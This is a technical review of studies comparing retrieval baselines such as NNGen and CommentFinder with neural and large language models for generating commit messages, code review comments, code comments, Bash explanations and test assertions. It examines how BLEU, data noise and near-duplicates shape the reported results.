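Part of the argument holds if we give partial credit. Suppose we count how many words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into another. Turning the copied message directly into the reference never takes more edits than turning it into the best possible message first and then into the reference. With an identical diff, the copied message and the reference come from the same distribution, so those two steps take the same number of edits on average. Copying therefore needs, on average, at most twice as many edits as the best possible message. If the best message needs three edits, copying may need six, enough to replace every word in a message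 of the median length that Etemadi and Monperrus found. BLEU is not a distance in this sense, so the bound doesn't apply to it. The theory makes it plausible that copying works when neighbours are very close, but it doesn't predict a score on any of these tasks.

### Fluent text and rare words

A copied message also has the advantage that a developer wrote it, so it usually reads naturally and may contain a project's own vocabulary. Generative models usually output the most probable sequence, which tends to favour common words. Suppose reviewers of a certain kind of function name one of 40 classes, each in 2 percent of cases, and write "this class" in the other 20 percent. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and outputs the most probable wording will always write "this class", while copying will name a class 80 percent of the time.

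That makes the copied comments more specific, but not more often right. When the neighbour provides no information about which class is involved, copying matches the reviewer's wording only 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the model. Rare words give copying an advantage only when similar code tends to need the same rare word and the model hasn't learned that connection.

Hong and Baik illustrate the argument with the `getArray` function. The generative model's comment on it consists mostly of common words, such as "it" (46,654 occurrences in the training data) and "should" (26,721). The copied comment contains "Also" (7,476), "Java" (7,016), "internal" (1,621) and "IIRC", short for "if I recall correctly" (123), all of which the model left out. However, Hong and Baik define a rare token as one with at most 100 occurrences, so none of these four words is rare. The only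 rare word in the example is "ReadOnlyArray", which occurs once, and the model got it right. Hong and Baik attribute this to the name's presence in the input code.

Hong and Baik's counts for the whole training set are stronger evidence. Of the 25,717 distinct tokens in the review comments, 87.5 percent occur at most 100 times, and 73.4 percent of the comments contain at least one such token. A system that never produced a rare word therefore could not fully reproduce most reference comments. Hong and Baik also counted the rare words that five generative models got right, and every model got more right when given similar examples. They did not do this for plain copying, so it remains unclear how much of a retrieval baseline's score comes from rare words.

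A copied comment can read naturally and still be irrelevant. For one function that could leave a file open after an error, the reviewer suggested try-with-resources, a Java construct that closes files automatically. CommentFinder instead copied "STDERR as exit() follows", which a reviewer had presumably written about quite different code.

### What an average can hide

If copying works very well on some test items and badly on the rest, its average score describes neither group. Suppose 40 percent of the items have a near-duplicate, a training example almost identical to them. Copying scores 60 on those items and 5 on the others, so its average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 5 = 27. The table compares it with two imaginary generative models:

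| System | Items with a near-duplicate (40%) | Other items (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 60 | 5 | 27 |
| Even generator | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Lookup-like generator | 55 | 5 | 25 |

The even generator loses to copying on average but beats it by 20 points on the 60 percent of items that have no near-duplicate. A tool that used this generator for those items and copied for the rest would average 39. The lookup-like generator has the same average as the even one but never beats copying, so combining it with copying would gain nothing. A published result of 27 for copying and 25 for generation could come from either generator, although only the even one is useful when there is no near-duplicate.

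Real networks may resemble the second generator more than the first. Liu and colleagues had two raters compare 200 messages from the translation-style network with their references, on a scale from 0 to 7. The average score was about 3.4, but only 11.5 percent of the messages scored 3 or 4, while 26 percent scored 0 and 25.5 percent scored 7. Nearly all the good messages had a close match in the training set, as they would if the network behaved like lookup. Liu and colleagues did not check how many of the poor messages also had a close match, so the ratings don't show how the network's quality changed with similarity.

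Separating the two patterns requires scores for individual items, grouped by how similar each item is to its nearest neighbour. A BLEU score calculated over the whole test set can't provide these.

### Where copying should fail

If near-duplicates explain copying's success, its score should fall as their share of the test set shrinks. In the example, copying averages 5 + 55s, where s is the share of items with a near-duplicate. It falls behind the even generator once s drops below 36 percent, so a fairly small change in the test set can reverse the ranking. At 20 percent, copying averages 16, the lookup-like generator 15 and the even generator still 25. The two generators had the same average on the original test set, so changing the share of near-duplicates can distinguish them.

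Copying should also fail when the answer must contain a new name. A copied message contains only words from one old message, while a generative model may be able to take a name from the input, as happened with `ReadOnlyArray`. The translation-style network could not do this for names outside its fixed vocabulary, so newer models should have a larger advantage on these items.

Some names are unavailable to both methods. Liu and colleagues found that 180 of the 3,000 test messages contained a word that appeared in neither the training set nor any test diff. One message described removing references to the original "CompilerInput", but the diff showed only `inputs.remove(oldInput)`, and the type of `oldInput` was declared elsewhere in the project. A system needs the surrounding code or prior knowledge of the project to supply that word.

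## Head-to-head tests on commit messages

Most comparisons of copying and generation on commit messages use NNGen as the retrieval baseline. NNGen has not changed since 2018, while the generative models have gone from small translation-style networks to large language models. It beat the early networks, even when they had far more training data. Against later models, the result depends on which commits researchers test and which score they use.

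### NNGen and the first network

Liu and colleagues built NNGen after they found close matches in the training set for 70 of the 71 good messages from Jiang and colleagues' network. In one case, a developer added the line `import h2o_hosts` to a Python test file with the message "missing import". The network wrote "Add h2o_hosts". The training set contained a commit that added the same module to another test file's imports, with the message "add h2o_hosts". If most of the network's good messages came from reproducing close matches like this one, a program that looked up the closest match directly should do about as well.

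It did better. The table gives BLEU-4 over the whole test set and the percentages of the output's one- to four-token sequences (p₁ to p₄) that also occur in the reference.

| Data | System | BLEU-4 | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Network | 31.92 | 38.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Original | NNGen | 38.55 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Cleaned | Network | 14.19 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
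| Cleaned | NNGen | 16.42 | 27.6 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

NNGen outscored the network by 21 percent on the original data and by 16 percent after cleaning. Both systems scored far below what is possible on the data. Liu and colleagues calculate that a program would score 92.94 on the original data if it matched every reference except the 180 that contain unavailable words, and did only as well as the network on those.

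Liu and colleagues call NNGen more than 2,600 times faster than the network, but nearly all of that difference is training time, and the network has to be trained only once. After training, the network took 4.5 minutes to write the 3,000 test messages, nine times as long as NNGen.

### How noisy messages raised both scores

Cleaning removed about 16 percent of the commits, mainly from a bot in the Liferay project that always wrote "ignore update" and a file name. The other noisy messages followed patterns such as "update readme" and "bump version". Of the 71 good messages the network generated, 37 percent had noisy references, more than twice the share of noisy messages in the test set.

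After cleaning, the network's BLEU score fell by 55.5 percent and NNGen's by 57.4 percent, so neither original score is a good measure of performance on ordinary commits. The similar falls don't show that the two systems work alike, because the removed messages were regular enough to be easy for almost any method.

The precisions suggest that the bot had a large influence. Longer sequences normally match less often than shorter ones, as they do on the cleaned data. On the original data, however, both systems matched a slightly larger share of four-token sequences than of three-token sequences, which can happen when many of the matches come from long messages reproduced almost whole. This version of BLEU adds up the counts over the whole test set, so a long bot message has more influence than a short human one. One of the bot's messages has 12 tokens, counting punctuation, and so contains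 nine four-token sequences, while a six-token message contains only three.

Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with B-Norm, their case-insensitive variant of BLEU, which averages the scores of individual messages so that long ones get no extra weight. The network's score fell from 31.11 to 21.60 and NNGen's from 34.74 to 23.07, a drop of about a third in each case instead of more than half.

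They also scored the noisy and ordinary test messages separately. A network trained on the original data scored 94.43 on the 479 noisy messages and 19.09 on the other 2,521. The weighted average is 31.1, which matches its score on the full test set. When Tao and colleagues also removed the noisy messages from the training data, the score on the ordinary messages rose to 21.60. The fall therefore came from losing easy test messages, since training on the smaller, cleaner set improved the score.

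By the same arithmetic, NNGen scored about 96 on the noisy messages, nearly the same as the network, assuming that removing noisy training examples didn't change its answers on the ordinary ones. On the ordinary messages, it would then have led the network trained on noisy data by 4 points, but it led the one trained on clean data by only 1.5. Part of NNGen's original advantage probably came from noisy training examples harming the network more.

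### More data and other networks

Liu and colleagues left open whether their result would hold on a large collection. Tao and colleagues tested this on MCMD, which has 360,000 training commits per language, about sixteen times as many as in the cleaned data. NNGen had the best average B-Norm over the five languages, at 17.82, though no system scored highest in every language. Jiang and colleagues' network averaged 14.12.

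On the Java commits, NNGen scored 17.81 and the same network scored 12.39, a much wider gap than on the small cleaned set. The two collections contain different commits, so the extra data may not have caused the wider gap. Still, a larger training set gives a copying program more neighbours to choose from, so there is no reason to expect more data to help only the network.

PtrGNCMsg, a network that extends its vocabulary by copying unfamiliar words from the diff, scored 15.33 on Java, still lower than NNGen, which copies whole messages from other commits. NNGen led on B-Norm in all of the four Java collections that Tao and colleagues tested except the one without duplicates.

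They had also hoped to test CC2Vec, which uses a neural network to compute a vector for each diff and copies the message of the diff with the closest vector. They found that its published scores came from code that chose the neighbour by BLEU similarity between diffs, much as NNGen does in its second step. When they changed the code to use the vectors, the score dropped significantly. They left CC2Vec out of their comparison because they could not confirm that the code matched the paper.

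### Large language models with sixteen examples

Wu and colleagues compared NNGen with six large language models from 2023 and 2024, none of them trained specifically for commit messages. They also included CCT5, a model pretrained on code changes and then fine-tuned for the task, and COME, a hybrid that chooses between a generated message and a retrieved one.

Each prompt to the language models contained an instruction, sixteen earlier diffs with their messages, and then the new diff. A program selected the examples by Jaccard similarity and put the closest one last. The test therefore compared copying one retrieved message with writing a new message when sixteen retrieved ones were available.

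Wu and colleagues tested how the choice of prompt examples affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's commit messages on 200 validation commits, running each setting five times. The average BLEU score was 13.40 with sixteen random examples and 19.26 with sixteen similar ones. BM25 and OpenAI's embeddings did about as well as Jaccard similarity, with scores between 18.0 and 18.9. Scores dropped when the number of random examples was raised to 128.

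The gain from similar examples was largest in Java, JavaScript and C#, the three languages in which NNGen also scored highest on the full test set. This is only suggestive because there were so few commits per language, but it is consistent with the model reusing wording from its examples where good neighbours were available.

The main results are BLEU scores averaged over five languages. The last two columns give results for the two parts of MCMD-New: newer commits from projects already in MCMD, and commits from other projects in five other languages.

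| System | MCMD | Newer commits | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 17.98 | 26.90 | 26.69 |
| CCT5 | 15.96 | 19.62 | 31.02 |
| COME | 25.07 | 28.63 | 34.22 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.04 | 32.99 | 32.63 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 18.05 | 33.15 | 32.59 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 13.50 | 27.15 | 27.53 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 8.35 | 18.51 | 16.40 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 6.77 | 9.22 | 7.20 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 5.96 | 8.43 | 6.98 |

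On MCMD, GPT-3.5-Turbo and NNGen were practically level overall. NNGen led by 4.3 points in C#, and GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 0.4 to 1.7 points in each of the other four languages. Judging by the test on 200 commits, GPT-3.5-Turbo would probably have been well behind with random examples.

The generative models do better against copying on METEOR and ROUGE-L than on BLEU. GPT-3.5-Turbo beat NNGen by 16.1 to 12.0 on METEOR and by 25.2 to 23.2 on ROUGE-L. CCT5, a fine-tuned model, also beat NNGen on both, although it lost on BLEU.

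Putting similar examples in the prompt did not guarantee a good score. Claude-3-Haiku and the two Qwen models scored below NNGen on all three collections. On MCMD, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored a third as much as NNGen, even with sixteen close neighbours in its prompt. It would probably have scored much higher by repeating the closest neighbour's message. These were small or inexpensive models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

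### Newer commits and retraining

GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead over NNGen grew from almost nothing on MCMD to 6.1 points on the newer commits, whose messages can't have been in the model's training data. Its score rose by 83 percent, whereas we would expect a drop if recall of test messages had raised its score on MCMD. This argument doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which came out in 2024 and whose training data may include some of the newer commits, but its scores are nearly identical to GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

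NNGen's score also rose, by half. Since the program was the same, the newer commits must have had closer neighbours, more repetitive messages or both. The language model gained from whatever made copying easier and from something else, possibly message quality, since human raters found the newer references slightly better.

CCT5 and COME were at a disadvantage on the newer commits because Wu and colleagues reused versions trained on MCMD, which contains no commits from 2022 or later. NNGen and the prompted models could probably draw on recent commits, because the new collection had its own training set. Wu and colleagues attribute COME's loss to poor generalization, but the lack of recent training data may explain much of it.

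The results on the new languages support this. When CCT5 and COME were trained on the new collection, CCT5 went from 7.3 BLEU points behind NNGen to 4.3 points ahead, and COME finished slightly ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The projects and languages also changed, so retraining may not account for the whole difference. But a fine-tuned model with up-to-date training data clearly can beat copying on BLEU.

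### Messages that explain what changed and why

A model may also score lower than a program that copies old messages because the reference messages are poor. If developers often write "update urls.js", the copying program can score well, while a model that describes the change gets almost no credit. *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by choosing better references and leaving the systems unchanged.

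One study first compared GPT-3.5 with RACE, a neural network that receives the nearest neighbour as extra input, on about 380 ordinary commits from the MCMD dataset in each of three languages. GPT-3.5 received only the diff and an instruction, and scored lower than RACE. The study's second test set contains 500 commits in each of eight languages, all with messages that state both what changed and why. For Java, the selection began with 20,159 test commits, and removing those that changed files in other languages left 11,746. A trained classifier reduced these to 4,167, and human evaluators selected the final 500.

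On this set GPT-3.5 averaged 26.15 BLEU, RACE 19.90 and NNGen 15.25. This reversed the ranking of GPT-3.5 and RACE, although neither system had changed. NNGen still beat most of the older generative models, including CodeBERT (11.86), PtrGNCMsg (12.64) and Jiang and colleagues' network (3.00), and it beat RACE in Java and C++.

The average also combines two different groups of languages. In the five languages from MCMD, NNGen averaged 20.1 and GPT-3.5 averaged 26.8. In Go, PHP and Rust, which came from another collection, NNGen averaged 7.1 and GPT-3.5 averaged 25.1. That collection provided less training data, and no developer had commits in both its training and test sets. Both differences make it harder for NNGen to find a close neighbour, whereas GPT-3.5 did not use neighbours in this test.

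Better messages may not fully explain the reversal, because Xue and colleagues selected different commits rather than rewriting the messages of the same ones. Excluding changes to build files, documentation and other languages probably removed many routine commits whose messages are easy to copy. The MCMD commits also date from before 2021, so GPT-3.5 may have seen them during training. However, *CommitSuite* (2026), a benchmark that has curated messages and includes NNGen, fits the message-quality explanation and raises the possibility that older tools have adapted to the noise in typical commit data.

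### Apache commits in 2026

The most recent comparison is in *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The CAMGen system adds information about the rest of a project to a language model's prompt, but the paper's baselines are more useful here. They include NNGen, four trained models and DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model that received only the diff. Unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo in Wu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.2 had no retrieved examples, so comparing it with NNGen directly compares generation with copying.

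The test set has 7,522 commits from Apache Software Foundation projects, split about equally among Java, C++ and Python. Xiong and colleagues excluded these commits from the training data, retrained the four models that require training, and rebuilt NNGen's index from the remaining commits. CoRec, like RACE, is a network that uses retrieved examples while generating messages.

They used Google BLEU, so their scores are not comparable with those above. Google BLEU counts all matching sequences of one to four tokens together and divides by the number of sequences in the output or the reference, whichever is larger. The copied FindBugs message shares five of 14 sequences with its reference if we ignore capitals, so it scores 36, compared with zero on ordinary BLEU-4. The table also gives embedding similarity, multiplied by 100.

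| System | BLEU, Java | BLEU, C++ | BLEU, Python | Similarity, Java | Similarity, C++ | Similarity, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 6.11 | 6.57 | 7.96 | 32.83 | 35.50 | 37.50 |
| CoRec | 9.57 | 7.63 | 8.73 | 36.49 | 36.75 | 37.52 |
| RACE | 8.89 | 7.89 | 9.68 | 43.09 | 40.06 | 41.59 |
| COME | 11.79 | 11.49 | 10.42 | 46.35 | 48.86 | 48.39 |
| CCT5 | 13.01 | 12.21 | 10.71 | 47.45 | 50.49 | 49.08 |
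| DeepSeek-V3.2, diff only | 9.71 | 8.92 | 10.53 | 53.15 | 55.91 | 57.36 |

NNGen had the lowest score in all six columns. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat it by 2.4 to 3.6 points on BLEU and by about 20 points on embedding similarity. Any two commit messages about software will have something in common, and there is no score for messages chosen at random, so it's hard to tell how much of NNGen's similarity of 33 to 38 comes from finding a relevant neighbour.

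Which of the two strongest systems ranks first depends on the measure. On BLEU, CCT5 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 3.3 points in Java and C++ and by 0.2 in Python, but on embedding similarity DeepSeek-V3.2 led by 5.4 to 8.3 points. Human raters also preferred DeepSeek-V3.2's messages.

A likely reason is that trained models learn how developers in these projects phrase their messages. In one Apache project, a developer wrote "[HUDI-2094] Supports hive style partitioning for flink writer", where the label refers to an issue report. A language model given extra information about the functions involved described the same feature but followed a different convention, starting with "feat(flink):". A trained model can learn to begin with "[HUDI-", and a message copied from the same project may also contain it, but neither method can derive the issue number from the diff. BLEU gives credit for matching the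 familiar part of the label, even though this doesn't show whether the system understood the change.

DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have seen some of the test commits in training, because Apache projects are public and the test had no cut-off date.

### What changed between 2018 and 2026

NNGen scored 38.55 in 2018 and 6.11 on Apache's Java commits in 2026. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the studies used different formulas and very different commits. Jiang and colleagues had filtered out over 98 percent of the commits they collected by limiting length and wording, and the ones that remained were unusually easy to copy.

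We know most about the effect of cleaning the data, because Tao and colleagues trained the same network on different data and scored it on the same ordinary commits. Cleaning lowered both systems' overall scores and reduced but did not eliminate NNGen's lead, so noise alone can't explain why NNGen won in 2018.

The results also depended on the model. On the Apache commits, where every system had the same test set and metrics, CoRec, from 2021, was hardly better than NNGen on embedding similarity in C++ and Python, whereas CCT5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were far ahead. The newer models are larger and were trained on much more code and text, and DeepSeek-V3.2 may have seen some of the test messages during training. The comparison therefore can't show how much of their lead comes from describing new changes better and how much from having memorised more old ones.

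The effect of message quality is even harder to isolate. The ranking of GPT-3.5 and RACE reversed with a different choice of test commits, but the commits differed in the type of change as well as the message. A cleaner experiment would keep the diffs fixed, have developers write better messages for them, and score the same outputs against both the original and the new messages.

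## Head-to-head tests on review comments, code comments and test assertions

Whether copying a retrieved example works better than generation depends on the task. On review comments for Java functions, copying still outperforms fine-tuned models, although every system scores very low. On code comments, it matches many trained networks but does worse than the best ones. On test assertions, it clearly outperformed the first neural generator, but a pretrained model has since done better.

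### Review comments

Tufano and colleagues pretrained a small version of T5, a network that turns one text into another, on code and text from Stack Overflow and from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions. They then trained it to write review comments. In 2022 the CommentFinder paper compared its retrieval baseline with this model. CommentFinder was 49 times faster and, with one suggestion per function, reproduced 32 percent more of the reviewers' comments exactly.

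Hong and Baik ran both systems again in 2025. They added a second retrieval baseline, UniXCoder-IR, which compares functions using UniXcoder's vectors instead of word counts. They also added four more generative models, including CodeT5+ (an extended version of CodeT5) and AUGER (a T5 model that receives tags marking the lines under review). The table gives their results on 16,780 test functions. The exact-match counts are calculated from the percentages.

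| System | Type | Exact match | Functions matched | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommentFinder | Retrieval | 2.80% | 470 | 12.41 |
| UniXCoder-IR | Retrieval | 2.79% | 468 | 12.80 |
| CodeT5+ | Generative | 1.71% | 287 | 11.59 |
| CodeT5 | Generative | 1.39% | 233 | 9.91 |
| CodeReviewer | Generative | 1.23% | 206 | 9.27 |
| AUGER | Generative | 1.10% | 185 | 9.78 |
| Tufano and colleagues' T5 | Generative | 0.87% | 146 | 9.32 |

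Both retrieval baselines beat all five generative models on both measures, but none of them did well. CommentFinder failed to reproduce the reviewer's comment for 97 percent of the functions, and CodeT5+ failed for 98 percent. The difference of 183 functions is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about one function in 90.

Some of the comments scored as wrong may still have been useful. The reviewers' comments average 26 tokens, so reproducing one exactly is hard. Reviewers can also object to many things in one function, while the data set records only one objection. For one function, the reviewer wrote "what is 2? make final". CommentFinder and the T5 model both answered "Braces", presumably a complaint about missing curly brackets. Exact match counts both as wrong, although the complaint may have been fair.

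Short stock remarks like "Braces" are the easiest comments to match exactly, so some of the few hundred matches in the table may be weak evidence of how well a system analysed the code.

CommentFinder had 3.2 times as many exact matches as the T5 model in 2025, compared with 1.32 times as many in the original 2022 test. Both tests probably used the same data, because Hong and Baik's training and test sets add up to 151,019 functions, the same number as in the 2022 evaluation. If CommentFinder also scored about 2.8 percent in 2022, the T5 model must have scored about 2.1 percent, which is better than any of the five generative models in the rerun. Hong and Baik retrained the models with their own settings, which may have made them weaker. CommentFinder beat the T5 model in both tests, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

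Exact match also ranks the generative models differently from a count of correct rare tokens. A system can mention the right class or method without reproducing the reviewer's sentence. The T5 model came last on exact match but produced 3,238 correct rare tokens, second only to CodeT5+ with 3,489. CodeReviewer had 60 more exact matches than the T5 model but produced 2,703 correct rare tokens.

The choice between word counts and neural vectors hardly mattered, changing exact match by about two functions and BLEU by 0.4 points. Combining retrieval with generation did help, as the same five generators reached 2.0 to 3.0 percent when they received retrieved examples as extra input.

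Hong and Baik left out large language models. They cite an earlier study in which a fine-tuned LLaMA model scored below Tufano and colleagues' T5 on this collection. That version of LLaMA had fewer than 7 billion parameters, and much stronger models have replaced it, so the table doesn't show whether copying would still lead today.

### Missing baselines in code review research

The table would seem to show steady progress without its first two rows, because CodeT5+ has almost twice as many exact matches as the T5 model. Many papers on code review include only that kind of comparison. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* covers 24 approaches published between May 2015 and April 2024, selected from 691 publications. Researchers compared 15 of them only with black-box models, whose decisions a person can't readily follow. Only two of the 24 are themselves retrieval baselines.

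Comparing results across papers doesn't reliably show whether a new model beats copying, because 22 of the 48 combinations of task and metric in the 24 studies occur in only one paper. Researchers therefore usually have to run a retrieval baseline on the same data.

The review also includes an experiment in which two simple models, built on trivial features of a code change, predicted whether reviewers would comment on the change. They matched or outperformed more complex models, including transformers, but this task is much simpler than writing the comment. The result supports including simple baselines but provides no evidence about retrieval.

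### Code comments and an untuned search engine

In *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues tested retrieval on comments that describe finished functions. They indexed the training functions of each data set in Solr, an open-source search engine, with default BM25 settings. For each test function, they searched with its code and copied the comment of the top result. They compared the copied comments' scores with published results for neural models.

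Each data set comes with its own variant of BLEU, so only scores in the same row of the table are comparable. Where the published results cover more than one neural model, the table gives the range of their scores.

| Data set | Retrieval | Neural models |
|---|---|---|
| DocString1 (Python) | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| DocString2 (Python, shorter examples) | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| DeepCom1 (Java) | 45.6 | 44.6 |
| FunCom1 (Java, split by project) | 18.1 | 19.6 |
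| FunCom2 (Java, split by project) | 18.2 | 18.7–19.9 |
| DeepCom2f (Java, split by project) | 32.7 | 34.9–38.2 |
| CodeNN (C#) | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| German–English news translation | 2.2 | 42.7 |

Retrieval beat the neural models on three of the seven code data sets and came within two points of them on both versions of FunCom. Its largest win, on DocString1, is probably due in large part to a weak neural model, an early network. On DocString2, where the neural model was a transformer, retrieval led by only 0.2 points.

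Retrieval scored low on CodeNN, and Gros and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset has few near-duplicates to copy. Its "comments" are the titles of Stack Overflow questions, and the site's users redirect repeated questions to the earlier one. Better retrieval could have raised the score, since an earlier retrieval baseline had reached 13.7 on CodeNN, but even that was well below the neural model's 20.4.

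The last row, on news translation, is a check on the method. News sentences rarely recur, so copying the translation of the most similar German sentence almost never works. High retrieval scores are therefore due to these code data sets, rather than to BLEU being high for any program that copies.

To find out why translation models might struggle with code, Gros and colleagues drew 10,000 random pairs of examples from each data set and measured how similar the two inputs were and how similar the outputs were. Among pairs with some similarity in both inputs and outputs, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.70 for German–English translation and between 0.01 and 0.15 for code comments. They conclude that similar code is much less likely to have similar comments than similar German sentences are to have similar translations.

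Retrieval works only if similar code has similar comments, but it can succeed even when the two kinds of similarity are almost uncorrelated across random pairs. Two functions picked at random are rarely close, while a retrieval baseline uses the closest of tens of thousands or more, which may include a near-duplicate for many test functions. The correlation also depends heavily on which pairs are included. When Gros and colleagues included the pairs with no similarity, the figure for translation fell from 0.70 to 0.02, lower than for most of the code data sets.

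Retrieval scores can also vary greatly within one data set. Across DeepCom2f's ten splits into training and test projects, the retrieval score ranged from 20.6 to 48.4, while the average gap between retrieval and the best neural model was only 5.5 points. Neural scores probably vary across the splits in the same way, so comparing a retrieval score from one split with a neural score from another would be almost meaningless.

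### Copying a comment from the same class

Gros and colleagues then tried a cruder baseline than retrieval, pairing methods from the 1,000 largest projects on GitHub and treating one method's comment as the output and the other's as the reference. They sampled 5,000 pairs from different projects, 5,000 from the same project, and 5,000 from the same class (a unit of code that groups related methods).

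Pairs of comments from different projects averaged a BLEU score of about 3, and pairs from the same project scored a few points higher. Pairs from the same class scored between 21.2 and 24.8, depending on the BLEU variant. Gros and colleagues had already removed methods that only read or set a value, and had kept only one of any methods that shared a name, because the comments on such methods would have been especially alike.

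Suppose one method in a class has the comment "Returns the first element of this list." and another has "Returns the last element of this list." Using one comment for the other method scores 59.5 on BLEU if the full stop counts as a token, even though the comment then names the wrong end of the list. Comments contain many stock phrases, such as "returns true if" and "factory method for". Gros and colleagues found that three-word sequences recur far more often in code comments than in news text.

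This result is stronger evidence against the neural models than BM25's success. A retrieval baseline uses the new function's code, if only by counting words, to find a similar function. A network that ties with it may have learned at least as much about how code relates to comments. Copying the comment from a random method in the same class ignores the function's code. If that scores about 22, a network that scores 20 may have learned how comments are usually phrased but little about what the function does.

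How same-class copying compares with neural models varies by data set. With the BLEU variant used for FunCom, copying scored 24.8, higher than every neural model in the FunCom table. With the variants used for the two DeepCom data sets, it scored 23.5 and 21.5, far below the networks' 38.2 and 44.6. The methods also came from different collections, and Gros and colleagues warn that the scores are not exactly comparable.

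Same-class copying also uses a comment written by the class's own developers, which a network tested on new projects doesn't have. It is best seen as a way to calibrate BLEU rather than as a rival system. To estimate the upper end of the scale, Gros and colleagues scored 40 pairs of methods that do equivalent jobs in different software libraries. Their descriptions averaged only about 32 BLEU, though they were shorter than the other comments. That is fewer than ten points above the score for a description of the wrong method.

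### Running both approaches under the same conditions

Gros and colleagues took the neural scores from other papers, whose authors may have prepared their data differently. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Information Retrieval and Deep Learning Approaches for Code Summarization*, avoided this problem by running all the systems themselves on four Java data sets. Their neural models were PLBART, which is pretrained, and SiT, which is trained from scratch.

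Zhu and colleagues used four retrieval baselines, NNGen and three versions of BM25 that represent code differently. One version splits compound names, one keeps only alphabetic tokens, and one converts the code into a sequence that follows its grammatical structure. Two of the four data sets are split at random within projects, and the other two by project. Zhu and colleagues also removed duplicates from the test sets, which removes some of the easiest cases for copying.

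Zhu and colleagues scored the outputs with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, calculating BLEU both over the whole test set and as an average of individual scores. This guards against the problem seen with commit messages, where a fine-tuned model could beat NNGen on one metric and not on another. They also propose a simple way to combine retrieval with a neural model.

### Bash commands in 2026

The most recent comparison is on Bash, a command language for Linux. In *Bash-Commenter*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four retrieval baselines and 22 other systems on 1,064 single-line commands. To build their own system, also called Bash-Commenter, they further trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 on Bash scripts, then on commands with comments, and finally on pairs of correct and subtly wrong comments.

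| System | Type | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Retrieval | 19.24 | 26.35 | 38.49 |
| NNGen | Retrieval | 27.85 | 27.69 | 45.88 |
| Transformer | Trained from scratch | 19.97 | 25.22 | 44.01 |
| HBCom | Trained network | 32.76 | 30.18 | 53.44 |
| CodeBERT | Pretrained, fine-tuned | 24.83 | 27.16 | 47.36 |
| CodeT5 | Pretrained, fine-tuned | 28.70 | 29.49 | 48.36 |
| Bash2Com | Pretrained, fine-tuned | 32.57 | 30.26 | 51.80 |
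| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 2.67 | 27.67 | 19.64 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Prompted | 5.12 | 28.63 | 30.33 |
| Bash-Commenter | Further trained LLaMA | 33.40 | 58.26 | 57.03 |

NNGen, by then eight years old, beat 17 of the 22 systems on BLEU. It lost to Bash-Commenter by 5.6 points and to CodeT5 by less than one point. The commands are unusually easy to copy from because they average only 8.5 tokens and the 8,469 training examples use just 466 distinct Bash commands.

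BM25 scored 8.6 points lower than NNGen, so a paper that included only BM25 would have shown nearly every trained network outscoring retrieval. NNGen's second step takes word order into account, which may help when the order of options determines what a command does. BM25 gives more weight to rare tokens, and the rarest token in a short command may be a file name that has little to do with the command's purpose.

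GPT-4.1 may have understood many of the commands despite its BLEU score of 2.67. The reference comments average 12 tokens, and longer explanations score badly because most of their words are not in the reference. GPT-4.1 and NNGen were level on METEOR, which also rewards covering the reference's words. Every prompt contained the same three varied examples of commands with comments, so the language models had no close neighbour to imitate. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

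Fine-tuning on the collection's commented examples alone raised LLaMA's score from 5.12 to 16.39, still 11 points below NNGen. The model passed NNGen only with both additional training stages. Two older fine-tuned models reproduced a spelling mistake from the training comments, writing "directori" for "directory". The mistake would appear whether a model copied whole comments or composed new sentences from words it had learned.

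Bash-Commenter's METEOR score needs some caution because it is almost twice HBCom's, although the two models are nearly level on BLEU. The version with only basic fine-tuning scored 45.46 on METEOR, far above NNGen's 27.69, but scored below NNGen on BLEU and ROUGE-L. Yu and colleagues credit their training method, but the pattern could also arise if they used a different implementation of METEOR for their own model than for the baselines.

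Yu and colleagues did not test retrieval on their second set, 1,046 scripts of several lines each. On these scripts, Bash-Commenter scored 22.15 on BLEU and the best prompted model scored 12.03. They left out older models partly because CodeBERT accepts only 512 tokens, but BM25 and NNGen have no such limit. Longer scripts probably have fewer close neighbours, so running retrieval on them would have been a useful test of where copying fails.

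### Test assertions

ATLAS, the first neural assertion generator, is a translation-style network. Its developers collected 2.5 million test methods from GitHub, then removed duplicates and every case whose assertion needed a token the network could not produce. About 158,000 examples remained.

ATLAS was trained on two versions of the data, the original code and a copy that replaces uncommon names with numbered labels, so that `assertEquals(1, patterns.size())` becomes `assertEquals(1, IDENT_5.size())`. With labels, the network only has to choose the right one from those already in its input. *Using Transfer Learning for Code-Related Tasks* (2022) reports an exact match rate of 31.42 percent for ATLAS on the labelled version and 17.66 percent on the original code. With five attempts per test, the figures were 49.69 and 23.33 percent.

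In 2022 another group, whose first author is also named Yu, built a baseline that copies the assertion from the training example with the highest Jaccard similarity to the new test prefix and method. They built two more versions that replace any method names, variables or constants in the copied assertion that don't fit the new test. One chooses replacements by comparing words, and the other also uses a neural network.

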